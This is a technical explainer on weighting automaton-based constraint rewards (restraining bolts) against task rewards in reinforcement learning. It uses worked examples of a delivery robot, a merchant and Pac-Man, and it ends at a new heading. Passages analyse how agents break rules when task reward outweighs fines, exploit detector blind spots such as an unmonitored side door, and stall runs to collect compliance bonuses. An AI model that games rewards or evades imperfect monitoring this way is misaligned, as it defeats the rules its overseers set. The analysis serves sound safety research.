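# Weighting automaton constraint rewards against task reward in reinforcement learning

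## What is a restraining bolt, and how is its reward added to the task reward?

A restraining bolt is an add-on that steers a reinforcement learning agent towards obeying rules. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent receives a number, the reward, after each action and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The bolt tracks one or more rules about what may happen over time, and adds its own number to the agent's reward depending on whether the agent has kept them. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the technique. The name comes from Star Wars, where owners fit a restraining bolt to a droid to limit its actions.

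In reinforcement learning, a restraining bolt changes only the agent's reward, unlike the fictional device, which blocks actions outright. The agent earns a task reward for its original job, and the bolt adds a constraint reward. The bolt's effect depends on the weight, which is the size of the constraint reward relative to the task reward.

*Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) compares the original restraining bolt with three later variants. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) uses one of those variants to train neural networks that play Pac-Man under rules. All three variants still add a number to the task reward.

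### The agent's decision problem

The standard model of an agent's situation is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a. "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards do not depend on earlier states or actions.

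Suppose a delivery robot works in an office building. Its state consists of its position and whether it is carrying a parcel. It can move, pick up a parcel and put one down. It earns its task reward when it delivers a parcel to the right office. Two routes lead from the mail room to the offices, and the shorter one runs through a corridor that the building's management has closed.

A policy assigns an action to every state. The value of a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from following it, with later rewards counting for less:

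value = expected sum of (first reward) + γ × (second reward) + γ² × (third reward) + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Discounting makes a parcel worth more the sooner it arrives, so without an added rule, the route through the closed corridor has the higher value. An optimal policy is one with the highest value. A discounted problem with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and never randomises. The agent does not initially know the transition probabilities or the rewards. It has to learn from experience, using an algorithm such as Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state.

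### Turning a rule into an automaton

The Markov assumption makes many rules awkward to reward. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a robot that may enter a restricted area only after acquiring permission. Whether an entry is acceptable depends on what happened earlier, which the robot's current position does not show. Whether the delivery robot has obeyed the rule "never enter the closed corridor" also depends on its history. When it is back in the mail room at noon, its position and load do not show whether it used the corridor at ten.

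The bolt's designer therefore writes each rule in LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces, a language for describing sequences of events. A trace is a record of what was true at each step. De Giacomo and Vardi define LTLf in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Its formulas combine propositions, which are true or false at each step, using "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators. "Next φ" is true at a step if there is a following step and φ is true there. "φ until ψ" is true if ψ holds now or at some later step and φ holds at every step before that. The abbreviation "eventually φ" means that φ holds at some step from now to the end of the trace, and the abbreviation "always φ", written □φ, means that φ holds at every such step.

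If c stands for "the robot is in the closed corridor", the robot's rule is □¬c, which means that c is false at every step. Rules of the form "Y before Z" can also be written as formulas. If p stands for "the caretaker gives permission", the formula □¬c ∨ (¬c until p), where ∨ means "or", allows the robot into the corridor only once the caretaker has given permission.

An agent's history so far is always finite, so a formula interpreted over finite traces is either satisfied or not at every step. Some formulas also change meaning on finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that "always eventually φ" requires φ to keep recurring on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it requires only that φ be true at the last step. A designer who reuses formulas from ordinary temporal logic can therefore get a weaker rule than intended.

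Every LTLf formula has a matching automaton, a finite state machine that processes a trace one step at a time. It has a finite set of states Q, an initial state, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that maps the current state and new observation to the next state. After any number of steps, the automaton is in an accepting state exactly when the trace so far satisfies the formula.

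For □¬c two states are enough:

- "Kept" is the initial state, and it is accepting. The automaton stays there for as long as c is false.
- "Broken" is not accepting. The automaton moves there the first time c is true and never leaves.

The automaton for the permission rule has three states: waiting, permitted and broken. The first two are accepting. The automaton moves from waiting to permitted when permission comes, or to broken if the robot enters without permission, and then stays there. These states record all the history that the rule needs. Complicated rules can need many more states. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, though Brafman and colleagues report that most automata are a manageable size.

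### The bolt, the product and the summed reward

In the 2019 definition, a restraining bolt is a set of pairs (φ₁, r₁), …, (φₘ, rₘ), together with the set of propositions that appear in the formulas. Each φᵢ is an LTLf formula and each rᵢ is the constraint reward for satisfying it. (The definition also admits LDLf, an extension of LTLf with regular expressions, and works the same way for both.)

The bolt and the agent observe different features of the world. De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot knows its own position and the locations of the items and people. It must serve exactly one drink and one snack to each person and no alcohol to minors, so the bolt needs each guest's identity, age and items received, none of which the robot can sense. In the office building, the delivery robot might have only its map position, while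 the bolt has a feed from the door system that shows when the robot is inside a closed section. The agent doesn't receive the bolt's readings, but it does receive the current state of each automaton as an additional input. Without that input, it could not behave differently at different stages of a rule, such as before and after the caretaker gives permission.

Putting the two together gives a larger Markov decision process, the product. Each of its states is a list (q₁, …, qₘ, s): the state of every automaton, followed by the agent's own state. One step of the product goes like this. The robot, in state s, takes action a, and the world moves it to s′ with whatever probability the original problem had. The bolt's sensors register which propositions are now true. Each automaton moves from qᵢ to a new state q′ᵢ according to its transition function. The agent then receives

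R(s, a, s′) + the sum of rᵢ over every i for which q′ᵢ is an accepting state.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the product is also optimal for the original task with the bolt attached. The product is an ordinary Markov decision process, so Q-learning and similar algorithms run on it unchanged. The designer doesn't have to specify how the bolt's propositions relate to the agent's own features, because the world or a simulator supplies that connection during training. The same bolt can also be used with several agents.

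In the summed reward, the bolt adds rᵢ at every step at which automaton i is in an accepting state. The automaton for □¬c starts in an accepting state and stays there until the robot enters the corridor. With a positive r, the robot therefore receives r at each step from the start and permanently stops receiving it when it first enters. Brafman and colleagues include the same pattern among their examples, as a reward for a condition that has held at every step so far. To give the reward only once, a designer can use a special proposition, Done, which becomes true when the episode (one complete run of the task) is over, and write a formula that the trace can satisfy only at that point. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) instead uses formulas that describe violations and attaches penalties to them.

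### What the 2019 paper leaves open

The construction takes the numbers r₁, …, rₘ as given. De Giacomo and colleagues' only guidance on choosing them is that the bolt needs the order of magnitude of the agent's original rewards to set a scaling factor. In a footnote, they say that finding the right scaling factor is an important issue in reinforcement learning but outside the scope of the paper.

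The order of magnitude of single rewards is little help in predicting which of two policies the agent will prefer. A bolt for the delivery robot adds r at every step, while the task reward comes once per delivery, and the preference depends on each policy's discounted total reward over the whole run. That total depends on the length of the routes, the number of parcels and γ, as well as on the size of each reward. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, accordingly describe the original technique as relying on manually selected rewards.

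The paper gives different accounts of how much obedience to expect. The implementation section says that, with enough training, the learned policy will in general satisfy the bolt's specifications. The conclusions give no guarantee that the agent will meet the constraints, either during training or afterward, because a designer may write any formula over any features, including one the agent has no means of satisfying ("You can't teach pigs to fly"). Checking that the optimal policy obeys the rule requires first building a model of how the agent's actions affect the bolt's propositions, then verifying the policy against that model. *Restraining Bolts for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020), a short summary of the work, likewise says only that the agent learns to conform "as much as possible".

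The experiments support the optimistic statement, but they don't test it hard. In the video game Breakout, the agent earns task reward for each brick it hits, and the bolt asks it to clear the columns from left to right. Two agents, one that can only move its paddle and one that can also fire at the bricks, learned to do this under the same bolt. An agent that follows the order can still hit every brick, so it loses little beyond some delay. In Sapientino, a children's game in which a small robot visits coloured cells on a grid, the agent has no competing task; without the bolt, it learns only how to move around. The experimenters also chose the training times so that a run would always find a policy consistent with the rules, and their software reset the episode whenever an automaton reached a state from which no formula could be satisfied. None of these tasks offers the agent a large reward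 for breaking the rule, whereas the delivery robot at the mouth of the corridor is offered one.

An agent might violate a rule because the rule is impossible to keep, as with the pigs, or because the agent could keep it but gets a higher summed reward by breaking it. Separating these two cases requires a definition of obedience that does not refer to the size of any reward.

### Hard constraints

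A hard constraint requires the agent to first minimise violations, to zero where possible, and only then maximise task reward. It takes two forms, depending on whether zero violations is achievable.

Where it is, the demand is that the probability of ever breaking the rule be zero. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a formulation that fits. The agent maximises its expected reward subject to

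P(the agent visits an unsafe state at some step) ≤ ξ,

where ξ is a threshold that the designer chooses. Setting ξ = 0 gives the hard constraint. The product supplies the unsafe states: for the delivery robot they are all the states in which the automaton is in "broken". In this way a rule about history becomes a condition on single states.

A more common formulation requires that the expected discounted sum of some cost not exceed ξ. Wachi and colleagues call this one of the most popular choices, partly because the cost then has the same mathematical structure as the reward. When ξ is above zero, this constraint is less strict. If each run costs 1 when the robot enters the corridor and 0 when it does not, an undiscounted limit of 0.1 permits an entry in one run out of ten. At ξ = 0 the two formulations are equivalent, because costs are never negative and their expected sum can be zero only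 if the probability of incurring any cost is zero. Discounting with a positive γ does not change this.

Suppose the floor outside the corridor is wet and the robot starts there. Whatever it does, even if it stands still, it might slide into the corridor. Every policy then has some probability of violation, so the problem with ξ = 0 has no solution. A designer could raise ξ, but would need to know how much safety is attainable to choose a sensible value.

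In this case the hard constraint takes its second form, a strict order of priority. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines this form for agents with several rewards in ranked order. ("Lexicographic" means ordered as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.) The procedure keeps the policies that maximise the first expected reward, then keeps those among them that maximise the second, and so on. If the first reward is −1 for each violation and the second is the task reward, the robot on the wet floor must leave it in the way that gives the smallest expected number of violations. Its deliveries matter only in choosing between policies that tie on that number. Where zero violations are possible, the procedure keeps exactly the policies that never violate the constraint, so it also covers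 the first form.

If the wet patch lies on every route to the offices and the robot starts safely in the mail room, strict priority keeps it there all day, because that policy has the fewest violations. Neufeld and colleagues raise this drawback in their Pac-Man work, noting that when some risk of violation is inherent in the environment, an agent under strict priority may give up its main task to avoid even a slight increase in that risk. Designers may therefore reasonably question whether they want a hard constraint, but that is separate from whether a given bolt enforces one.

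### Why the best policy for the sum may break the rule

Nothing in the optimality theorem mentions violations. It concerns the summed reward, and the value of a policy under that sum splits into two parts:

value = (value of the task reward) + r × N,

where N is the expected discounted number of steps at which the automaton is in an accepting state. The split holds because expectations add up and both rewards share the same γ. Wachi and colleagues note the same identity for rewards and safety costs.

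Compare two policies for the delivery robot on a dry day, when it can stay out of the corridor with certainty. The long way round has the larger N, because the automaton never leaves "kept". The corridor has the larger task value, because parcels arrive sooner. The corridor wins the comparison whenever

(task value by corridor) − (task value the long way) > r × (N the long way − N by corridor).

Both sides are finite numbers, and a violation only lowers the sum, so a large enough gain in task value outweighs it. A hard constraint would rule out the corridor whatever the value of the left-hand side. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that when objectives have a strict order of priority, there is usually no straightforward way to write one scalar reward (a single number per step) that never gives the agent an incentive to favour a less important objective over a more important one.

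When the inequality holds, every optimal policy for the product sends the delivery robot through the corridor and so breaks the rule, because no policy that avoids the corridor can do better than the best long route. A learning algorithm that works correctly will therefore converge on a policy that breaks the rule, and further training will only make the robot break it more consistently.

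## When does a large task reward make breaking the rule optimal?

Suppose that each delivery gives the robot a reward of 10, that the legal route takes 10 steps and the route through the closed corridor takes 5, and that γ = 0.95. To keep the arithmetic short, the example omits the walk back, so the robot sets off with its next parcel as soon as it delivers the last one. Instead of rewarding compliance, the bolt now subtracts a penalty P every time the robot enters the corridor, which happens at step 2 of the trip.

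Whatever the robot receives at step k of the run counts γ^k times its size. (The earlier formula for value has one factor of γ fewer. The difference scales all values equally and affects no comparison.) By the legal route, parcels arrive at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on, which gives a value of

10 × (γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + γ³⁰ + …) = 10 × γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰) ≈ 14.9.

Through the corridor they arrive at steps 5, 10, 15 and so on, and the value before fines is

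10 × γ⁵ / (1 − γ⁵) ≈ 34.2.

The fines fall at steps 2, 7, 12 and so on, and cost P × γ² / (1 − γ⁵) ≈ 3.99P in total. The corridor is therefore optimal as long as

34.2 − 3.99P > 14.9,

that is, until P exceeds about 4.83. At P = 4 the corridor is still worth 18.2. At P = 5 it is worth 14.3, and the optimal policy stays out of it.

A fine of less than half the reward for a parcel is enough here because the corridor only speeds up deliveries that the robot could also make legally. The threshold simplifies to 10γ³ / (1 + γ⁵), where 10 is the delivery reward, so at a given γ it is a fixed fraction of that reward, here 0.483. If a delivery earns 100 instead of 10, the threshold rises to 48.3. The fine of 5 then no longer keeps the robot out, because the corridor is worth about 322 and the legal route 149. Only the ratio of fines to rewards matters, since multiplying all of them by the same positive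 number leaves the order of the policies unchanged.

The fine needed also depends on the number of trips. If the run ends after a single delivery, breaking the rule returns 10γ⁵ − Pγ² and obeying it returns 10γ¹⁰, so a fine of 1.94 is enough to make obeying optimal, even though the individual rewards are unchanged. Experimenters who lack such a calculation have to guess the fine. For example, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes comparison agents that lose either 1 or 1,000 for each step that ends in an unsafe state.

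Neufeld and colleagues work out a similar inequality for a merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell at a market, under a rule against taking wood from trees. Extracting a resource earns 50, and unloading it at the market earns 100. Their bolt pays r for every step at which the merchant has kept the rule, and in their calculation taking the wood forfeits r once. The wood brings in 50 immediately and 100 six steps later, so obedience is better only if

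r > 50 + 100γ⁶,

or about 103 at γ = 0.9. Unlike the delivery robot, the merchant gains something by the violation that no legal policy can obtain, so the bolt has to outweigh the whole of it.

In both examples, the optimal policy switches abruptly at the threshold, but the behavior of trained agents changes more gradually in an environment with random events. In Neufeld and colleagues' Pac-Man game, where eating a ghost earns 200 points and the rule forbids it, violations and score both fall as the penalty rises, and then level off.

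### A penalty that is large enough for any route

The exact threshold depends on the route lengths, which the agent doesn't know when it starts learning and the bolt's designer may not know either. A cruder calculation needs only γ and the minimum and maximum task reward per step, Rmin and Rmax.

Take a moment at which the agent can either break the rule or go on keeping it. If it breaks the rule, the most it can earn from the task is Rmax at every step from then on, which is worth Rmax / (1 − γ). If it keeps the rule, the least it can earn is Rmin at every step, worth Rmin / (1 − γ). Suppose the fine falls at the moment of choice and the agent can comply for the rest of the run. Then breaking the rule is worth at most Rmax / (1 − γ) − P, and keeping it is worth at least Rmin / (1 − γ). Compliance is better whenever

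P > (Rmax − Rmin) / (1 − γ).

The robot can turn back at the mouth of the corridor, so it decides whether to break the rule on the same step that carries the fine. Its task reward is 0 or 10, and the formula gives 10 / 0.05 = 200. A fine above 200 is certainly enough, but 200 is about 41 times the fine needed in the robot's case.

That factor has two sources. The bound allows for a task gain of 200, as if the corridor earned 10 at every step and the legal route earned nothing, but the real gain is 19.3. The bound also counts only one fine, but the robot incurs the fine on every trip and loses 3.99P in all. A designer who knows more about the task can use better estimates of the two values in the same argument. But the best estimates are the values of the optimal policies, and finding those is the problem the agent is meant to solve.

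The derivation also assumes that the agent maximises only the summed reward. Some widely used algorithms add a bonus for randomness in the agent's choices, which keeps the probability of every action above zero. For these agents, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that a large enough penalty reduces the risk of failure below any chosen positive level.

If the agent cannot be sure of complying, a fine can still push it towards the policy with the lowest risk, but the size of the fine then depends on how much difference the agent's choices make. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, treat this case for tasks without discounting, in which the run ends when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. Their penalty is

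(Rmax − Rmin) × D / C,

unless the lowest task reward is already a heavier penalty than that. D is the longest time, on average, that any policy takes to end the run. It does the work that 1 / (1 − γ) does under discounting, since both measure how long a gain can last. C is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely, with each pair of policies compared at the state where they differ most. In a world without chance C is 1. As chance takes over from the agent's actions C approaches 0, and the penalty grows without limit.

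Their example is a chain of four states in which every step carries a penalty of 1. The goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also 1, the optimal policy goes straight there, because that ends the run sooner. The agent heads for the goal once the penalty for entering the unsafe state exceeds 2, which is the value the formula gives for D = 2 and C = 1.

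Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state a converse that is too strong, namely that under any smaller penalty the optimal policy is unsafe whatever the task reward. If the last step to the goal earns 10 instead of costing 1, the range of rewards is 11 and the formula gives 22, yet the agent already prefers the goal with no penalty. Like the bound of 200 for the robot, their formula is for the worst task within a given range of rewards.

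### Fines that come late or not at all

So far, the penalty has come at the same step as the violating action, but it often comes later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car that is going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. The designer penalises the collision, which happens some steps after the driver's last chance to prevent it. The penalty may also never come, because the dangerous choice leads to a violation only some of the time.

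Suppose the fine arrives d steps after the choice, with probability at least p. Seen from the moment of choice, it is worth at least p × γ^d × P. This takes the place of P in the earlier inequality, and the sufficient penalty becomes

P > (Rmax − Rmin) / (p × γ^d × (1 − γ)).

With a reward range of 1 and γ = 0.99, an immediate and certain penalty has to exceed 100 to keep breaking the rule from being optimal. If the penalty comes 50 steps late, discounting leaves about 61% of it, and the requirement rises to about 165. If it also follows only one violation in a hundred, the requirement rises much more, to about 16,500.

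Thomas and colleagues prove a version of the delay bound for worlds without chance. They assume that once a violation has become unavoidable it happens within H steps. From then on the agent receives −C at every step and no task reward. A dangerous action can earn at most Rmax for H steps followed by −C for ever, while a safe one earns at least Rmin for ever. Comparing the two gives

C > (Rmax − Rmin) / γ^H − Rmax.

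The factor 1 / (1 − γ) is missing because C and the gain both recur at every step. The last term, −Rmax, appears because the task reward ends. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 50, C has to exceed 0.65 per step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 65, compared with 165 in the calculation above. The difference of 100 is the task reward that the agent gives up. Stopping the task therefore penalizes the agent as long as the task rewards are positive. If every step has a negative reward, as in the four-state chain, stopping benefits the agent, and the penalty has to offset that benefit as well.

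The same power of γ appears in *Safe Value Functions* (2021), where the threshold penalty contains the factor 1 / γ^T and T is the longest time to failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) combines delay and probability for a fine that the agent pays at every step, in proportion to a predicted risk of reaching an unsafe state. Over a long run the required weight approaches

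(Rmax − Rmin) / (η × γ^T),

where η is the level of risk at which the dangerous region begins and T is the number of steps before the agent enters it. Short runs need more, because fewer steps remain on which to charge the fine. At γ = 0.99, with entry at step 50 of a 60-step run, the requirement is 4.7 times as large.

All of this assumes that compliance is never fined. If a compliant choice also carries some risk of a fine, only the difference between the two expected fines deters the agent. An appendix by Thomas and colleagues outlines an extension to worlds with chance, and its main condition on C has the denominator

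q × γ^H − s.

The minimum probability that a dangerous action leads to a violation within H steps is q, and s is the maximum risk an action can carry and still count as safe. According to the appendix, q cannot be larger than s. With q no larger than s, the denominator is negative for every γ below 1, and raising the fine makes the required inequality harder to satisfy. The extension works only if dangerous actions are riskier than safe ones by a margin that remains after discounting.

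### Why a higher discount factor can help or hurt

Raising γ has two opposite effects on the sufficient penalty. It makes the agent care more about the distant future, so whatever the agent gains by a violation can add up over more steps. It also makes a delayed fine count for more at the moment of choice. For a certain fine that arrives 50 steps late and a reward range of 1, the two effects combine as follows:

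| γ | Largest future gain, 1 / (1 − γ) | Share of the fine left after 50 steps, γ⁵⁰ | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.005 | 1,940 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.077 | 260 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.364 | 137 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.605 | 165 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.951 | 1,051 |

The penalty is smallest where γ^d × (1 − γ) is largest. Setting the derivative of that expression to zero gives d × (1 − γ) = γ, or

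γ = d / (d + 1).

For d = 50, the best γ is about 0.98. A lower γ discounts the delayed penalty too heavily for it to have much effect, while a higher γ increases the possible gain from breaking the rule faster than it increases the discounted penalty. Even at the best γ, the sufficient penalty grows with the delay d and is roughly 2.7d when d is large.

Designers will seldom be free to choose γ to suit the bolt, because γ is part of the task's definition and changing it can change which policy is best even without a rule. Neufeld and colleagues similarly note that someone may already have tuned the merchant's γ to help it learn its main job.

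The bound can also exaggerate the effect of γ on a particular task. As γ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the robot's exact threshold, 10γ³ / (1 + γ⁵), rises only from 4.58 to 4.83, while the bound for an immediate fine rises from 100 to 200. As γ approaches 1, the threshold approaches 5 and the bound goes to infinity. The bound allows for a single violation that improves every later step, but the robot has to enter the corridor and incur the fine for each parcel it delivers early.

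### Task rewards without a ceiling

Every version of the bound contains Rmax, so none gives a usable figure when the task reward has no upper limit. A better proof would not help, because for every fixed P, some delivery reward makes breaking the rule optimal. The robot's fine of 200 was safe for any task with rewards between 0 and 10, but the corridor becomes optimal again once a parcel is worth more than about 414. A fine of a million fails when a parcel is worth a little over two million.

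A large enough task reward can make breaking the rule optimal even if the restraining bolt applies the penalty P at every step forever. The discounted penalties add up to P / (1 − γ), or 20P at γ = 0.95, so breaking the rule is optimal if it adds more than that to the task value.

A decision problem with finitely many states and actions always has a largest reward, but the bolt's designer may not know what it is. De Giacomo and colleagues intend the bolt and the agent to come from independent parties. For example, an office manager might write a corridor rule for every robot that will ever work in the building, including one that receives a thousand times the usual reward for carrying urgent medicine. Each robot's reward has a maximum, but no single maximum covers all the robots that might arrive, so choosing P is as hard as if the rewards had no maximum.

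The source of the constraint reward makes little difference. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes an earlier framework in which software judges assess an agent's conduct against moral values. The framework turns their judgement into a number and combines it with the task reward. If it adds the two, a large enough task reward will outweigh the judgement too.

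The bolt could cancel the task reward at the violating step as well as imposing a penalty. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this by replacing the task reward with a fixed penalty whenever the automaton enters a violating state. This removes any task reward the agent would collect at the moment of violation, however large. The agent still receives rewards that come after it has returned to permitted states, such as the delivery robot's 10, which arrives three steps after the robot enters the corridor.

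A designer can also cap the task reward, which restores a finite Rmax, but then the agent can no longer distinguish a parcel worth the cap from one worth far more. Or the designer can adjust the fine during training, as Thomas and colleagues do by recomputing it from the smallest and largest rewards the agent has met so far. The fine then changes automatically with the scale of the rewards, but it is too small for a record reward until the agent has found that reward, perhaps by breaking the rule. Keeping violations and task reward in separate value functions avoids the problem, because the agent never adds them together.

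### Fines from an unreliable detector

The bolt can penalize only the violations its sensors detect. Verma, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Perfect Observability is a Myth*, point out that the original restraining bolt assumes perfect knowledge of which propositions are true. A real bolt may depend on a camera with a blocked view or a classifier that makes mistakes. According to *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), methods for learning reward machines, which are automata that output rewards, also assume error-free detection of events, which robot sensors seldom provide.

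An unreliable detector can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. Suppose the door system notices a trip through the corridor with probability t, and reports one during a legal trip with probability f, also at step 2. The expected fines then cost 3.99 × t × P by the corridor and 2.25 × f × P by the legal route. The legal route is better when

(3.99t − 2.25f) × P > 19.3.

With a perfect detector, this gives the old threshold of 4.83. If the detector misses one entry in ten and raises a false alarm on one legal trip in twenty, the threshold is 5.54. If it misses half the entries and raises a false alarm on one legal trip in five, the threshold is about 12.5. A larger fine can make up for these errors as long as the bracket is positive. When f is more than about 1.77 times t, the bracket is negative, and larger fines only strengthen the incentive to use the corridor. The figure is above 1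 because corridor trips are shorter, so a robot that uses the corridor faces the detector more often. For a single choice between a legal and an illegal action, fines stop deterring the violation as soon as f reaches t.

The calculation assumes that every entry is equally likely to be detected. If the corridor has a side door that the sensors do not cover, entering through it incurs no penalty, and an agent that explores enough will find it. The p in the general bound must therefore be the probability of detection for the least-monitored way of breaking the rule, which can be close to zero even when the average over all entries is high.

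False alarms can also remove the incentive to follow the rule. If one moves the corridor rule's automaton into the "broken" state, which it never leaves, a restraining bolt that penalizes only the first violation can impose no further penalty. From then on, the best policy is to use the corridor freely.

A designer who knows the detector's error rates can correct the reward for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) replaces each observed reward with a surrogate whose expected value equals the true reward. For the corridor, the bolt would subtract P × (1 − f) / (t − f) from the reward whenever the detector reports an entry and add P × f / (t − f) on every trip without a report. The expected penalty is then exactly P for a corridor trip and zero for a legal one, and the threshold returns to 4.83. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the bolt subtracts 1.12P or adds 0.06P. The correction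 requires t to exceed f and both rates to be the same wherever the robot goes, so it does not work for the side door. It also does not correct errors in the automaton's state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) handles uncertainty about that state by defining the reward over beliefs about which state the machine is in.

Verma and colleagues penalise the agent when its behaviour is hard to see. For each proposition, a classifier gives a probability that it is true. The automaton treats the proposition as true if this probability is at least 0.5, and changes state accordingly. If the probability is between 0.5 and 0.9, the bolt also subtracts a fixed penalty. The designer usually sets this penalty below the reward for satisfying the rule, so that an uncertain success still earns a positive reward.

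One experiment used a six-by-six grid, where each step carried a penalty of 1.5 and reaching the goal earned 100. One rule required the agent to visit either the top-right or the bottom-left corner, but not both, and only once. The classifier for the top-right corner worked perfectly. The one for the bottom-left corner never gave a probability above 0.87, so a visit there always incurred an extra penalty. Both corners earned the same reward for satisfying the rule, and the trained agent visited the top-right one.

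The agent learned to keep the rule where the bolt could detect that it had. This is useful for rules that require something to happen. Under a prohibition, however, the agent can have an incentive to break the rule where the detector is likely to miss it, because an entry to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.4 counts as no entry and brings no penalty. The grid experiments do not test this danger, because the only detector that the paper reports as unreliable belongs to a rule that the agent could satisfy elsewhere without giving up the goal. In the video game Breakout, the paper's only other setting, the agent learned neither the game nor the rule.

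## Should the bolt reward compliance or punish violation?

The delivery robot has so far paid a fine for entering the corridor, whereas the original restraining bolt pays the agent at every step for having kept the rule. In a task that never ends, the two arrangements are interchangeable. Suppose the bolt pays r at each step until the robot first enters the corridor, at step k, and nothing from then on. The payments are worth

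r × (γ + γ² + … + γ^(k−1)) = r × γ / (1 − γ) − γ^k × r / (1 − γ).

The term r × γ / (1 − γ) is what the robot would collect by never entering. It is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which one is best. The rest is the discounted value of a single fine of r / (1 − γ) at the first violation. At γ = 0.95, a bonus of 1 per step deters the robot exactly as much as a one-off fine of 20.

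A designer can also combine rewards for compliance with penalties for violation. In *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues give each formula four reward values, which apply at steps where it is temporarily true, temporarily false, permanently true or permanently false. The corridor rule is temporarily true until the robot enters, since a later entry could still break it, and permanently false afterwards. In an endless task, only the difference between those two values affects how policies rank, so values of 1 and 0 rank policies the same way as 0 and −1.

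### When the agent controls the length of the run

Many tasks do end, and the agent's own actions often decide when. A compliant run of T steps then collects r × (γ + γ² + … + γ^T), which grows with T, so the term that was the same for every policy now favours policies that prolong the run. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a constant per step adds a fixed amount proportional to 1 / (1 − γ) under ordinary discounting, but if a run can be cut short, the constant accumulates only while the run survives.

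The problem also arises outside restraining bolts. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies rewards inferred from people's choices between equally long stretches of behaviour. These choices do not reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step, but that constant can change the optimal policy when runs differ in length.

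Some designers encourage longer runs on purpose. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching robots to move, includes a constant positive reward per step to make runs less likely to end too early. Longer runs are usually better for a robot that has to stay on its feet, but usually not for one that has to deliver parcels.

Conditional rules make the bonus especially easy to collect. A rule of the form "whenever β, then α" is satisfied at every step if β never happens. An agent under the rule "when at a tree, do not extract wood" earns the bonus at every step it spends away from trees. In their experiments, Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles and prolong their runs to collect more of these bonuses.

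### A merchant for whom no bonus works

They explain the problem with a small version of the merchant's world. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, where bandits attack. It can fight its way out or try to escape, which always fails. A rock, a tree and the market lie beyond the dangerous area. As before, extracting a resource earns 50, unloading it at the market earns 100, and the rule forbids taking wood. The three policies that matter have the following values from the dangerous area, counting the first step as step 0.

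- **Obey:** The merchant fights, takes ore at step 2 and sells it at step 10. The value is 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r × (1 + γ + … + γ⁹).
- **Take the wood too:** It also extracts wood at step 4, loses the bonus for that step and sells both resources. The value is 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r × (1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴.
- **Stall:** It stays in the dangerous area and keeps trying to escape. After 15 attempts its damage reaches the maximum, and it loses 50. The value is r × (1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

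The stalling merchant never touches a tree, so it complies perfectly and collects the bonus for 15 steps instead of 10. As before, obeying is better than taking the wood if r > 50 + 100γ⁶. It is better than stalling if

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸ × (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)).

At γ = 0.9, compliance requires r above 103.14 and finishing the job requires r below 59.99, so no positive r achieves both. As r rises past about 73.6, the best of the three policies changes directly from taking the wood to stalling.

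The result depends on the merchant losing r for only one step. Under the 2019 definition, "never take wood" would stay broken, so taking the wood at step 4 forfeits the bonus for all six remaining steps. Compliance then requires only

r > (50 + 100γ⁶) / (1 + γ + … + γ⁵) ≈ 22.0,

and any bonus between 22.0 and 59.99 makes obeying the best of the three policies. But that range exists only because the bandits end the run after 15 attempts. If the merchant could stall forever, finishing the job would require r below about 21.6, and once again no bonus would work.

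A lower γ can also help. Under Neufeld and colleagues' reward rule, any r between 76.2 and 123.3 works at γ = 0.8, but the designer of a bolt can rarely change γ.

Now replace the bonus with a fine P for taking the wood. At γ = 0.9 the values become

- 75.4 for obeying,
- 143.0 − 0.656P for taking the wood as well, and
- −10.3 for stalling.

Any fine above 103.14 makes obeying optimal. This lower limit is the same as before, but there is no upper limit because stalling earns nothing from the bolt.

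### Stalling in trained agents

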